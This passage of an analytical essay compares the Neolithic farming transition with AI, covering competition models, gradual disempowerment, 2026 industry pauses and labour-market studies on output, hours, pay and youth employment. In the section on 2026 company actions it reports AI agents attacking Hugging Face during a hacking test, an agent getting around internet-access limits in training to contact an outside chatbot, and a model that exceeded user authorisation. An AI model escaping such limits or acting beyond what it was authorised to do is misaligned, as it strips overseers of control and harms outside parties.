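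Dafoe tries to reconcile two schools of thought about technology. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with a logic of its own. Later sociologists studied how particular inventions came about, found people arguing and making choices, and dismissed the older view. Dafoe thinks each school saw what its methods allowed it to see. A study of one workshop or decade rarely includes a war, but over several centuries nearly every society has faced one. He compares the sociologists to scientists who know that wind and stones make waves but refuse to believe that the Moon affects the water level because they can't see how it would.

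On his account, people have plenty of freedom at a small scale, but a group that wants its way of life to last or spread needs resources, which leads it into economic and eventually military competition. Leaders also anticipate these pressures and can act to avoid a defeat before they suffer one. This makes the theory plausible in peacetime but harder to test, because a leader who fears rivals for no good reason behaves just like one whose fears are justified.

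Dafoe's best example is Japan. For more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, the country had little contact with the outside world and kept the samurai at the top of society. Japan stopped keeping up with European weapons, though Dafoe goes too far when he says that the government brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. Japanese smiths went on making matchlock guns, which farmers used against wild animals. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen, and its successors sent people abroad to learn Western industry.

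Japan could maintain its choice only while the sea protected it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that a people on the open steppes of Asia could not have lagged behind for two centuries as Japan did.

Another of Dafoe's examples is weaker. He says that Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local control, until the Second World War made them too expensive. But Parliament passed the law that led to the national grid in 1926, in peacetime, so cost seems to have been reason enough without a military threat.

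*Technological change and the international system* examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Government policies to promote technology were also related to worries about international competition. This supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry speeds adoption, but it doesn't show whether people were better off afterwards, which is the part of the farming story that makes the comparison with AI worrying.

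### Welfare against competitiveness

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe turned the argument into a model in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). According to The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people when the powerful no longer need their work, the model rates every society that the available technology allows on the welfare of its members and on how well it competes. In the model, societies that compete too poorly don't survive, even if their members live well.

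In an invented example, a society can be organised in three ways, each scored from 0 to 10 for welfare and for competitiveness. A gentle society scores 8 for welfare and 3 for competitiveness, a mixed one 6 and 5, and a harsh one 3 and 8. The harsh society needs a technology that doesn't exist yet. A society survives if its competitiveness is no more than 2 points below that of its strongest rival.

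| Situation | Strongest rival | Score needed to survive | Survivors | Best welfare among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology doesn't exist | 5 | 3 | Gentle, mixed | 8 |
| It exists and one rival turns harsh | 8 | 6 | Harsh | 3 |
| It also makes a (9, 4) society possible | 8 | 6 | Harsh | 3 |
| Defences let a society survive 5 points behind | 8 | 3 | All | 8 |
| A treaty costs harsh societies 2 points | 6 | 4 | Mixed, harsh | 6 |

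Even after the technology is invented, the first row, Dafoe's open door, still applies if no rival uses it. Once a rival turns harsh, the gentle and mixed societies must copy it or disappear, and welfare falls to 3 for everyone. In the third row, the technology has made a better life possible than anyone had before, yet people end up worse off because the better society can't defend itself.

The last two rows show the possible effects of restraint. Strong defences preserve every form of society, as the sea did for Tokugawa Japan until steamships weakened that protection. A treaty that only makes harsh societies less competitive preserves the mixed society but not the gentle one, so even an imperfect agreement can be worth having.

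The same pressure can also improve people's lives. If a new technology made a (9, 9) society possible, rivalry would push everyone into it. MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate both directions with bronze and iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, which concentrated power in their hands. Iron later allowed states to arm a large part of the population, and power spread out again. According to The Intelligence Curse, economic inequality fell too.

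The model's weakness is that a society's competitiveness can't be measured directly. If historians judge competitiveness by which societies survived, no evidence could contradict the model. The metals example partly avoids this problem, since historians can estimate how many soldiers a kingdom could equip without knowing who won its wars. For the model to apply to AI, organisations that hand decisions to machines would have to outperform those that don't on a measure other than survival.

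### How people could lose influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could push societies towards low welfare without any AI system plotting to seize power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. They think being needed matters more than being able to vote, strike or boycott, and that its importance is easy to overlook because people have always been needed.

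Consumer spending is around 70% of economic output in the United States, so workers influence what companies make by spending their wages. If AI does the work and wages shrink, companies have less reason to serve workers. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to software.

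States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. They also argue that destructive ideologies have so far tended to ruin the communities that believed in them, which limited the damage. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology going without human believers.

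Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Protecting culture through state regulation has the same drawback, since it gives the state more control over what people read and believe.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment isn't clearly a disaster, since many aristocrats stayed comfortable after industrialisation took most of their class's power. But they kept their property because courts and police, staffed by other people, protected it. A population that had also lost its influence over the courts would be in a weaker position.

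On this point, AI looks more dangerous than the Neolithic transition, because even the harshest grain state needed farmers. If AI brought the value of an extra worker close to zero, the elite in Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur's model of inequality would have almost no reason to share anything.

Selection by itself is slow, however. Suppose companies that let AI make most decisions grow by 10% a year, companies that require human approval grow by 3%, and no manager changes policy. If the AI-run companies start with 5% of the market, they need about 45 years to reach half. If they grow by 30% a year instead, they need about 13. *Spread of the cycles* makes a similar point about societies. The less successful ones take roughly 500 years to die out, much too slow to explain the Industrial Revolution.

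Most companies now adopting AI are acting on a forecast that competitors that hold back will fail. They have not survived a contest in which that happened. The forecast may be right, but managers also copy each other out of fashion, so rapid adoption is weak evidence that the companies that held back would have failed.

A better warning sign would be losing the ability to go back. *Spread of the cycles* describes early farming as reversible until the population exceeded what foraging could feed. The equivalent for AI may be the loss of skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, so the skills could disappear before AI does the work well. A company that has kept its experienced staff can stop using an AI system next month, but a profession that has trained nobody for 20 years would lack the people to do the work without it.

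*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who write about gradual disempowerment, assume that AI progress will be uninterrupted. The losses they describe could cause interruptions. Millions of people who lose their jobs may vote for restrictions while their votes still count, and a serious accident could halt development for a time. Such interruptions would have to last to change the long-term trend, though. Farming populations in Europe collapsed repeatedly but still grew over the long run.

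### Assadi's question

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. Such a future must differ significantly from what the people in charge beforehand would have chosen, but it need not be bad.

Farming is Assadi's main historical example. He disagrees with Diamond's word "mistake" because no one could decide for humanity. His argument fits the spread of farming through most of western Europe better than its slow beginnings in the Fertile Crescent, where foragers became farmers themselves. His belief that most people would have rejected farming is a guess, since some parents may have cared most about having a large family.

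He thinks that three things could let humanity choose. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Rivals could coordinate without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders did before ships could reach them. If none of these holds, Assadi doubts that anything would stop competition from deciding, which gives a minimum probability:

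P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these probabilities at 80%, 60% and 70% should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 34% or more. Assadi doesn't choose numbers, but he says that dismissing the possibility requires a set of highly confident beliefs. That depends on what counts as dismissing it. If each safeguard has a 63% chance of existing when the earlier ones have failed, the minimum probability of an evolutionary future is only 5%, and 63% is not high confidence. His stronger argument is that no world government has ever existed and the prospects for the other two safeguards are unclear, so even 63% may be too high.

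Assadi also asks why competition seems weaker today than it was for most of history. Many countries are rich enough to sustain inefficient habits, and technology changes so fast that the conditions favouring any set of institutions disappear before it can take over. The wealth and the rapid change could both end. If growth stopped and population kept rising, people could return to subsistence, and a long period of stable technology would give selection time to work.

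World government, the most obvious escape from competition, is also dangerous. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide tyranny could last much longer than a national one because its subjects would have no better country to compare it with and its rulers would not have to keep up with rivals.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Competition has often rewarded good treatment of people. The Intelligence Curse points out that the richest states today tend to have educated, productive and free citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. But this argument depends on states needing their people, which AI may change. It is strongest while machines can't yet do most physical work, because people will still have something to bargain with.

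A more promising reply is that only a few companies and governments lead in AI. The heads of the leading AI companies can meet and reach an agreement, which millions of foragers and farmers could not have done. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gains 5 and the other nothing. If the contest lasts only one month, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

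In a longer contest, a company that cheats gains 5 a month until the other company finds out, and 1 a month after that. If there is a 10% chance each month that the contest ends, a company does better by keeping the agreement as long as cheating is discovered within about six months. If the chance is 20%, it has to be discovered within about three. So inspection can make restraint worthwhile even for selfish companies. But the temptation to cheat would be much greater if the contest could end with one company permanently ahead.

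Assadi gives real examples of such bargains. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot a day, so that everyone had a turn at the good places. They enforced the system themselves. He also describes a proposal to have countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an environmental treaty. Deposits could also work for companies if they were larger than the gain from cheating.

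Governments have restrained technologies before. They agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Countries with very different politics have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. They gave up relatively little in these cases. Industry found substitutes for CFCs, and a country that bans cloning loses very little economic or military strength. AI may be useful for nearly everything, so a country that declined it would give up far more. Japan's Tokugawa rulers did give up something of great military value, but the sea protected them, and no rival tested their decision for two centuries.

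Dafoe doubts that people can easily steer technology by developing the safer parts first. They would need to find two workable paths that others were not already pursuing, and to predict where each would lead. He still thinks the approach is important, and it is the basis of work on AI safety. He gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have designed before cars became common.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

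If competition determines how AI companies behave, we should expect them to abandon any restraint that puts them at a disadvantage when their rivals don't share it. A company that kept such a restraint while rivals pulled ahead would be evidence of choice. A pause is much weaker evidence if it does little to set the company back, or if the company needs it to get a product working safely.

The clearest evidence for competition is the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the survival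 rule in the example above, in which only a society with enough of a margin can be gentle and survive. But Anthropic acted on what it expected rivals to do, and nobody knows whether keeping the pledge would have ruined it.

The first pauses came that summer, after security failures. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It announced the pause on 18 August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier training for several weeks.

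These decisions show that a company can stop, but they are weak evidence that it can do so for long, because the interruptions were short and partial and OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A company whose product attacks other businesses also has commercial and legal reasons to fix it, whatever its rivals are doing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

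This is what one would expect from people who want to slow down but won't do so alone. Evaluators reduce a company's lead less than slowing down would, so a company can accept them without waiting for the others. They could also carry out the inspections that would make a later agreement hold, if they can detect hidden training and are free to report it. No agreement followed at once. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September (Reuters, September 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, pointing to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse AI launch over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

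OpenAI's second pause is better evidence of choice. On 20 September, one of its agents got around limits on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026), OpenAI then stopped other training of its most capable models and any testing or use in which they operated tools. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) reported that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably keep to what users had authorised.

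Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, so OpenAI was giving something up by pausing while a rival moved forward. OpenAI's reasons for pausing were still partly commercial, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and in early October the pause was less than a month old. It would become strong evidence against Dafoe's view if OpenAI lost customers to its rivals and still held to its conditions.

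Governments did less to restrain the race. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a White House accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and none of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI.

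The companies chose to join the accord, but they did not agree to slow down. In the model's terms, a company that broke it would lose competitiveness only if customers, investors or the government punished it. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026) reports that Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. The accord would matter much more if this body could seriously penalize a company that ignored its auditor.

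Trump's refusal to slow down fits Dafoe's view if he was worried about losing to China, but he may simply have wanted the growth. How the two countries cooperate is a better test. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that on 25 September the United States announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Rivals who can tell an accident from an attack are less likely to panic, but the channel doesn't require either side to give up an advantage. An agreement to limit training, with inspections on both sides, would be the first large choice of a kind that Europe's foragers never had.

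## Output, hours and pay where AI is already used

Most people encounter AI as a tool their employer has bought, sometimes because its competitors have bought it too. Their experience would match the farming pattern if they produced more while working longer, earning no more or losing their jobs. Economists and software researchers published evidence on output, hours, pay and job losses in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly studied different groups of people, so the results are hard to combine.

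### Software output

The largest gains are in programming. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to check). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

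Some of that rise would have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. By this estimate, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Other methods gave estimates of 14% to 42% for the average gain since adoption, and the lowest could be due to chance. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably closer to the best case than to the average.

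Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

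| Stage of production | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to check the code, combine it and publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula behind Charles Jones's bottleneck estimate, this corresponds to a power of −3. If half of an economy's inputs became unlimited, output would rise by 26%, compared with 19% at the power of −4 that gives Jones's figure. But the elasticity estimate comes from software alone, and other industries may depend more or less on human effort.

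Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and measured their use by downloads or ratings. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A larger share of new apps now fail to attract even a modest audience. Unlike the extra grain from farming, which fed more people, much of this extra software has so far gone unused. The count excludes programs that companies write for their own use, which may account for most of the value.

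### Hours and intensity

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spent one day, to study 124,385 people outside the technology sector between 2004 and 2023. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the working week of people in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure grew by 3.75 hours relative to that of people at the 25th. The more exposed group also had less leisure, especially time for relaxing, socialising and travel. The increase in work is over a third of the ten hours or so of weekly leisure that Agta adults lose when their camps take up farm work.

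The size of this effect is hard to believe. The diaries end 13 months after ChatGPT's release, and people in jobs exposed to AI did not necessarily use it. If a third of them used chatbots regularly in 2023 and accounted for the whole difference, each would have worked more than 11 extra hours a week. Jiang and colleagues think monitoring also lengthens the working day, which could affect people who never open a chatbot. When offices closed in 2020, hours rose more in remote jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring software. This makes a smaller increase in hours plausible, but it would be due to surveillance as much as productivity.

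By contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no change in the recorded hours of Danish workers who used AI chatbots. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, ranging from accountants to teachers. It linked their answers to official records of hours and earnings, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the tools arrived. The estimates rule out an average effect on hours above 2%, or about 45 minutes in a standard 37-hour Danish week.

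The two results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A diary captures unpaid work done at home, which an employer's records may miss. Jiang and colleagues also found that the working day lengthened most where a few employers dominate hiring, so workers with more bargaining power might avoid this.

Work can also become more intense without becoming longer. In an earlier version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3%, a little over an hour a week. In the later version, 85% of users reported spending the saved time on other tasks at work. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that US workers with high AI exposure and adoption now switch between activities within their jobs noticeably more than other workers.

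In the study by He and colleagues, developers worked 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Code reviewers came under greater strain than developers. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, so reviewers were not reading twice as much code closely. The company also handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes than before, but some faults take longer to show. If any do appear, the same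 developers may have to fix code that nobody at the company has read.

### Pay

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings either, even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity. But the study could have missed a small rise in pay. If AI saves 3% of working time and the study can rule out only effects above 2%, workers could have received up to two thirds of the gain without the study detecting it.

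Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but these users were too few to raise the average. AI may have helped them do unfamiliar work, or ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before most of the gains at the company that He and colleagues studied, but American payroll records run to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the American records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to compare base pay in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and found little difference. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in the more exposed jobs. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of income in many of these jobs. Ahn and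 Carollo report that AI's positive effects on wage growth and hours have weakened markedly since large language models arrived. The weaker effect on hours fits poorly with the longer weeks in the diaries.

Higher output with little change in pay is the closest match to the farming pattern so far. But the output gains were measured among programmers and pay among other workers, so we can't conclude that employers kept all of a 46% gain.

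### Young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is hurting anyone concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, an American payroll company, and divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

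Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment is steady or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Critics of an earlier version of the study offered other explanations for its findings. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Others blame remote work, which may make it harder for beginners to find a job and learn it, or disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least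 exposed fifth.

| Difference between occupations that the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains little. The share of graduates explains about half. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the written, teachable knowledge that people acquire at university. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

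Timing is another difficulty, because young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs during the pandemic and then fell by 30. The end of the boom explains the first 13 points of the fall but not the other 17, and most of that fall came after ChatGPT. The gap between exposed and other jobs also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records and only 2 in a large government survey, although the two agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

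Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which is evidence against AI as the direct cause there. Firms that haven't adopted AI might still hold off hiring because they expect to need fewer people, and the Danish data end before capable agents became common. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms adopting AI hire more overall as they become more productive, which offsets most of the loss in exposed occupations.

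AI is probably responsible for part of the American gap, since the decline continued after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in jobs that people use AI to automate. The evidence doesn't allow a good estimate of how much. A survey of people who use AI at work doesn't include people who were never hired, just as the bones of early farmers don't include those of foragers who lost their land.

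### Differences from early farming

People have taken up AI at work partly because they like it. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one. Other workers had less choice. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who would not adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues.

Workers can also gain from AI as consumers, even if their own pay stays the same. Jiang and colleagues found that firms in competitive markets pass much of the benefit on to customers. If someone works 43.75 hours instead of 40 for the same weekly pay, an hour of work buys 8.6% less unless prices fall by the same percentage. If AI made a quarter of the household's purchases 10% cheaper, the prices it pays would fall by only 2.5% overall. This example is close to a worst case, since Jiang and colleagues also found higher hourly wages in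 more exposed jobs.

Workers who dislike the new conditions can look for another job, but Ahn and Carollo report that job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. Voters can also back a law on working hours or on taxing the gains, which would bind every employer in the country. Neolithic villages had no such remedy, so a family that chose to farm less could not stop its neighbours from farming more.

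The records also cover very little time. In the Malthusian example, people were still 89% better off than foragers four years after farming doubled income, so four years of data would not have shown the later decline. Early harm can also be a poor guide to later effects, because firms may be spending their first years of AI use on training and reorganisation, with higher pay to follow, as happened with earlier waves of computing.

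### Measurements that would show a trap

To show a welfare trap, researchers would need evidence that most of the people affected were worse off, that AI spread regardless, and that going back had become difficult. Denmark could provide much of the evidence on whether people were worse off. Researchers there already link surveys of AI use to pay records and could add time diaries that include unpaid evening work. If output per worker stayed high into the 2030s while real hourly pay was flat, hours were longer and prices had not fallen enough to compensate, a delay in passing on the gains would no longer be a good explanation for why workers had not benefited.

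Young people's employment and pay need to be tracked separately. Those who were 22 to 25 in 2026 will be in their early thirties by 2034. If their employment and pay have caught up with those of people who started work before ChatGPT, the lost hiring will have hurt them only temporarily. If not, the harm will have lasted, and employers may also run short of experienced staff.

Researchers could track firms that decline to use AI to test whether it spreads regardless of its effects on workers. If those firms lose customers while their staff report better working conditions, competition is overriding what workers want. If they survive, employers who adopt AI have more choice than they claim.

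It is hardest to test whether workers could go back to working without AI. When METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that required developers to do some tasks without AI, many more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work that way (METR, 2026). But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who dislike working without AI may still be able to do it. A better test would pay randomly chosen teams enough to give up AI for a few weeks every year and compare their work with what similar teams produced before AI was available to them. If they did much worse, they would have lost skills they need to go back.

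## How people arguing about AI use the farming revolution

People arguing about AI already cite the farming revolution, though the measurements that could reveal a welfare trap will take years to collect. Some cite it as a warning, others as reassurance, and a few only to indicate how large a change they have in mind. They mostly agree that farming eventually made people richer and healthier, but disagree about how much the thousands of years this took should count.

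### Farming as a warning

The most direct warning is *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its title responds to the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread much as electricity did. The post accepts that farming and industry were good in the long run, but argues that both harmed most of the people who lived through them. It estimates that the harm lasted about 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry. If AI continued the progression, the harm would last about a year.

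The author gives 2:1 odds, or a two-in-three chance, that if AI far more capable than people has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI was clearly doing more harm than good for some of the time before. Widespread agreement is a demanding test that farming itself might not pass, since scholars still dispute whether it harmed the first farmers.

The figure of 10,000 years for farming's harmful period is also doubtful. Heights in central Europe recovered long before industrialization, and they hardly fell in the Levant and China. The post in effect assumes that the harm lasted until the next revolution, so the drop from 10,000 years to 100 partly reflects the fact that revolutions have come closer together.

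The post does allow for exceptions, such as vaccines and sanitation, which helped people almost at once. Its author thinks technologies that raise production or help groups coordinate are different, because they mostly strengthen people who already have power. One commenter replied that even sanitation could impoverish a country if it arrived before better farming. The earlier Malthusian example supports this. If sanitation lowers the death rate by 0.005 at every income, the population grows by 44% and income per head falls by 17%, while life expectancy rises from 33 years to 35. Whether sanitation is an exception therefore depends on whether welfare is measured by income or by life expectancy.

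*Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?*, an Irish Examiner article by environmental campaigner Tony Lowes, applies Diamond's account to Irish jobs. Lowes begins with a friend in his late fifties who writes code for a small financial firm and may lose his job to AI. He writes that our ancestors "did not vote for inequality, disease, and landlords" when they began planting. But he says very few people would give up farming, towns and hospitals, and he wants the gains from AI to pay for shorter working hours and better services.

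Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, focuses more on power than on health in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). "Goliath" is his word for a society built from hierarchies enforced by violence. He told The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, that for such societies to arise, there must be goods that are easy to see, steal and store, weapons that a small group can monopolise, and land that people can't easily leave. Early Egypt, for example, had grain, bronze and a river valley surrounded by desert.

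Kemp thinks AI could recreate all three conditions. Data would replace grain, killer robots would replace bronze weapons, and mass surveillance would replace the desert. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025), a review of the book, quotes Kemp calling data "a crucial new lootable resource". Another review, Open Forum's *Goliath’s curse*, adds that laws and passports also enclose people today.

Data is less like grain than Kemp suggests. A family that loses its grain goes hungry, but someone still has their data after a company copies it. Any harm comes later, when the company uses the data to manipulate that person or to train a system that can do their job. Rulers also kept needing farmers, while a company that has trained a model on a translator's work may not need the translator again. In that respect data is more worrying than grain, because whoever takes it has less reason to look after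 the people who produced it.

Kemp expects that people will probably have less freedom even if the world avoids catastrophe and living standards rise. He also mentions farming communities in the Carpathian Basin that stayed fairly equal, so on his account farming made domination possible but not inevitable, and the same could be true of AI. His main remedy is to have randomly chosen citizens oversee governments and companies.

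In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise who controls a technology. Their best-known farming example comes from medieval England, long after the Neolithic. According to SwissCognitive's *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), better farming and building methods increased wealth and helped pay for cathedrals, but peasants were no richer in 1300 than in 1100.

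The Malthusian mechanism could have kept peasants poor even without greedy landlords. England's population at least doubled over those two centuries. In the earlier example, where income is A/√N, if population doubles and income stays the same, technique must have improved by 41%, with the extra people absorbing the whole gain. So the cathedrals are evidence that elites took a good deal, but the peasants' unchanging poverty is not. If landlords kept the peasants poor, the owners of AI could do the same to workers, but if population growth did, we can learn little from the example about a modern economy.

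Acemoglu and Johnson make a stronger case about industry. Johnson told MIT Sloan that workers struggled for 100 years to get any share of the gains from textiles and railways. Acemoglu and Johnson also warn about "so-so automation", such as self-checkout machines, which shift work to customers without making shops more productive. Early farming was different because it greatly increased the food from each hectare.

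Noah Smith, an economics blogger, complains on Noahpinion that *Power and Progress*, by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, uses "very odd examples" of inventions that failed to bring shared prosperity. One is artificial fertiliser, whose inventor, Fritz Haber, went on to develop chemical weapons. Fertiliser now helps to feed billions of people, so the complaint is fair if we judge inventions by how many lives they support.

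### Farming as reassurance or as a measure of size

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI uses the example of a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago to make the future of work look less alarming. He writes that the farmer would think many of us have fake jobs and are "playing games to entertain ourselves". Altman hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them.

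Altman's farmer lived thousands of years after farming began, so his comparison covers the move from farming to industry. The same comparison is less comforting for the move from foraging to farming. A forager who saw a later farming village would notice plenty of grain, but also hours of grinding and, in many places, shorter and sicker children. Unlike Altman's farmer looking at modern workers, the forager would be unlikely to think that the villagers were playing games.

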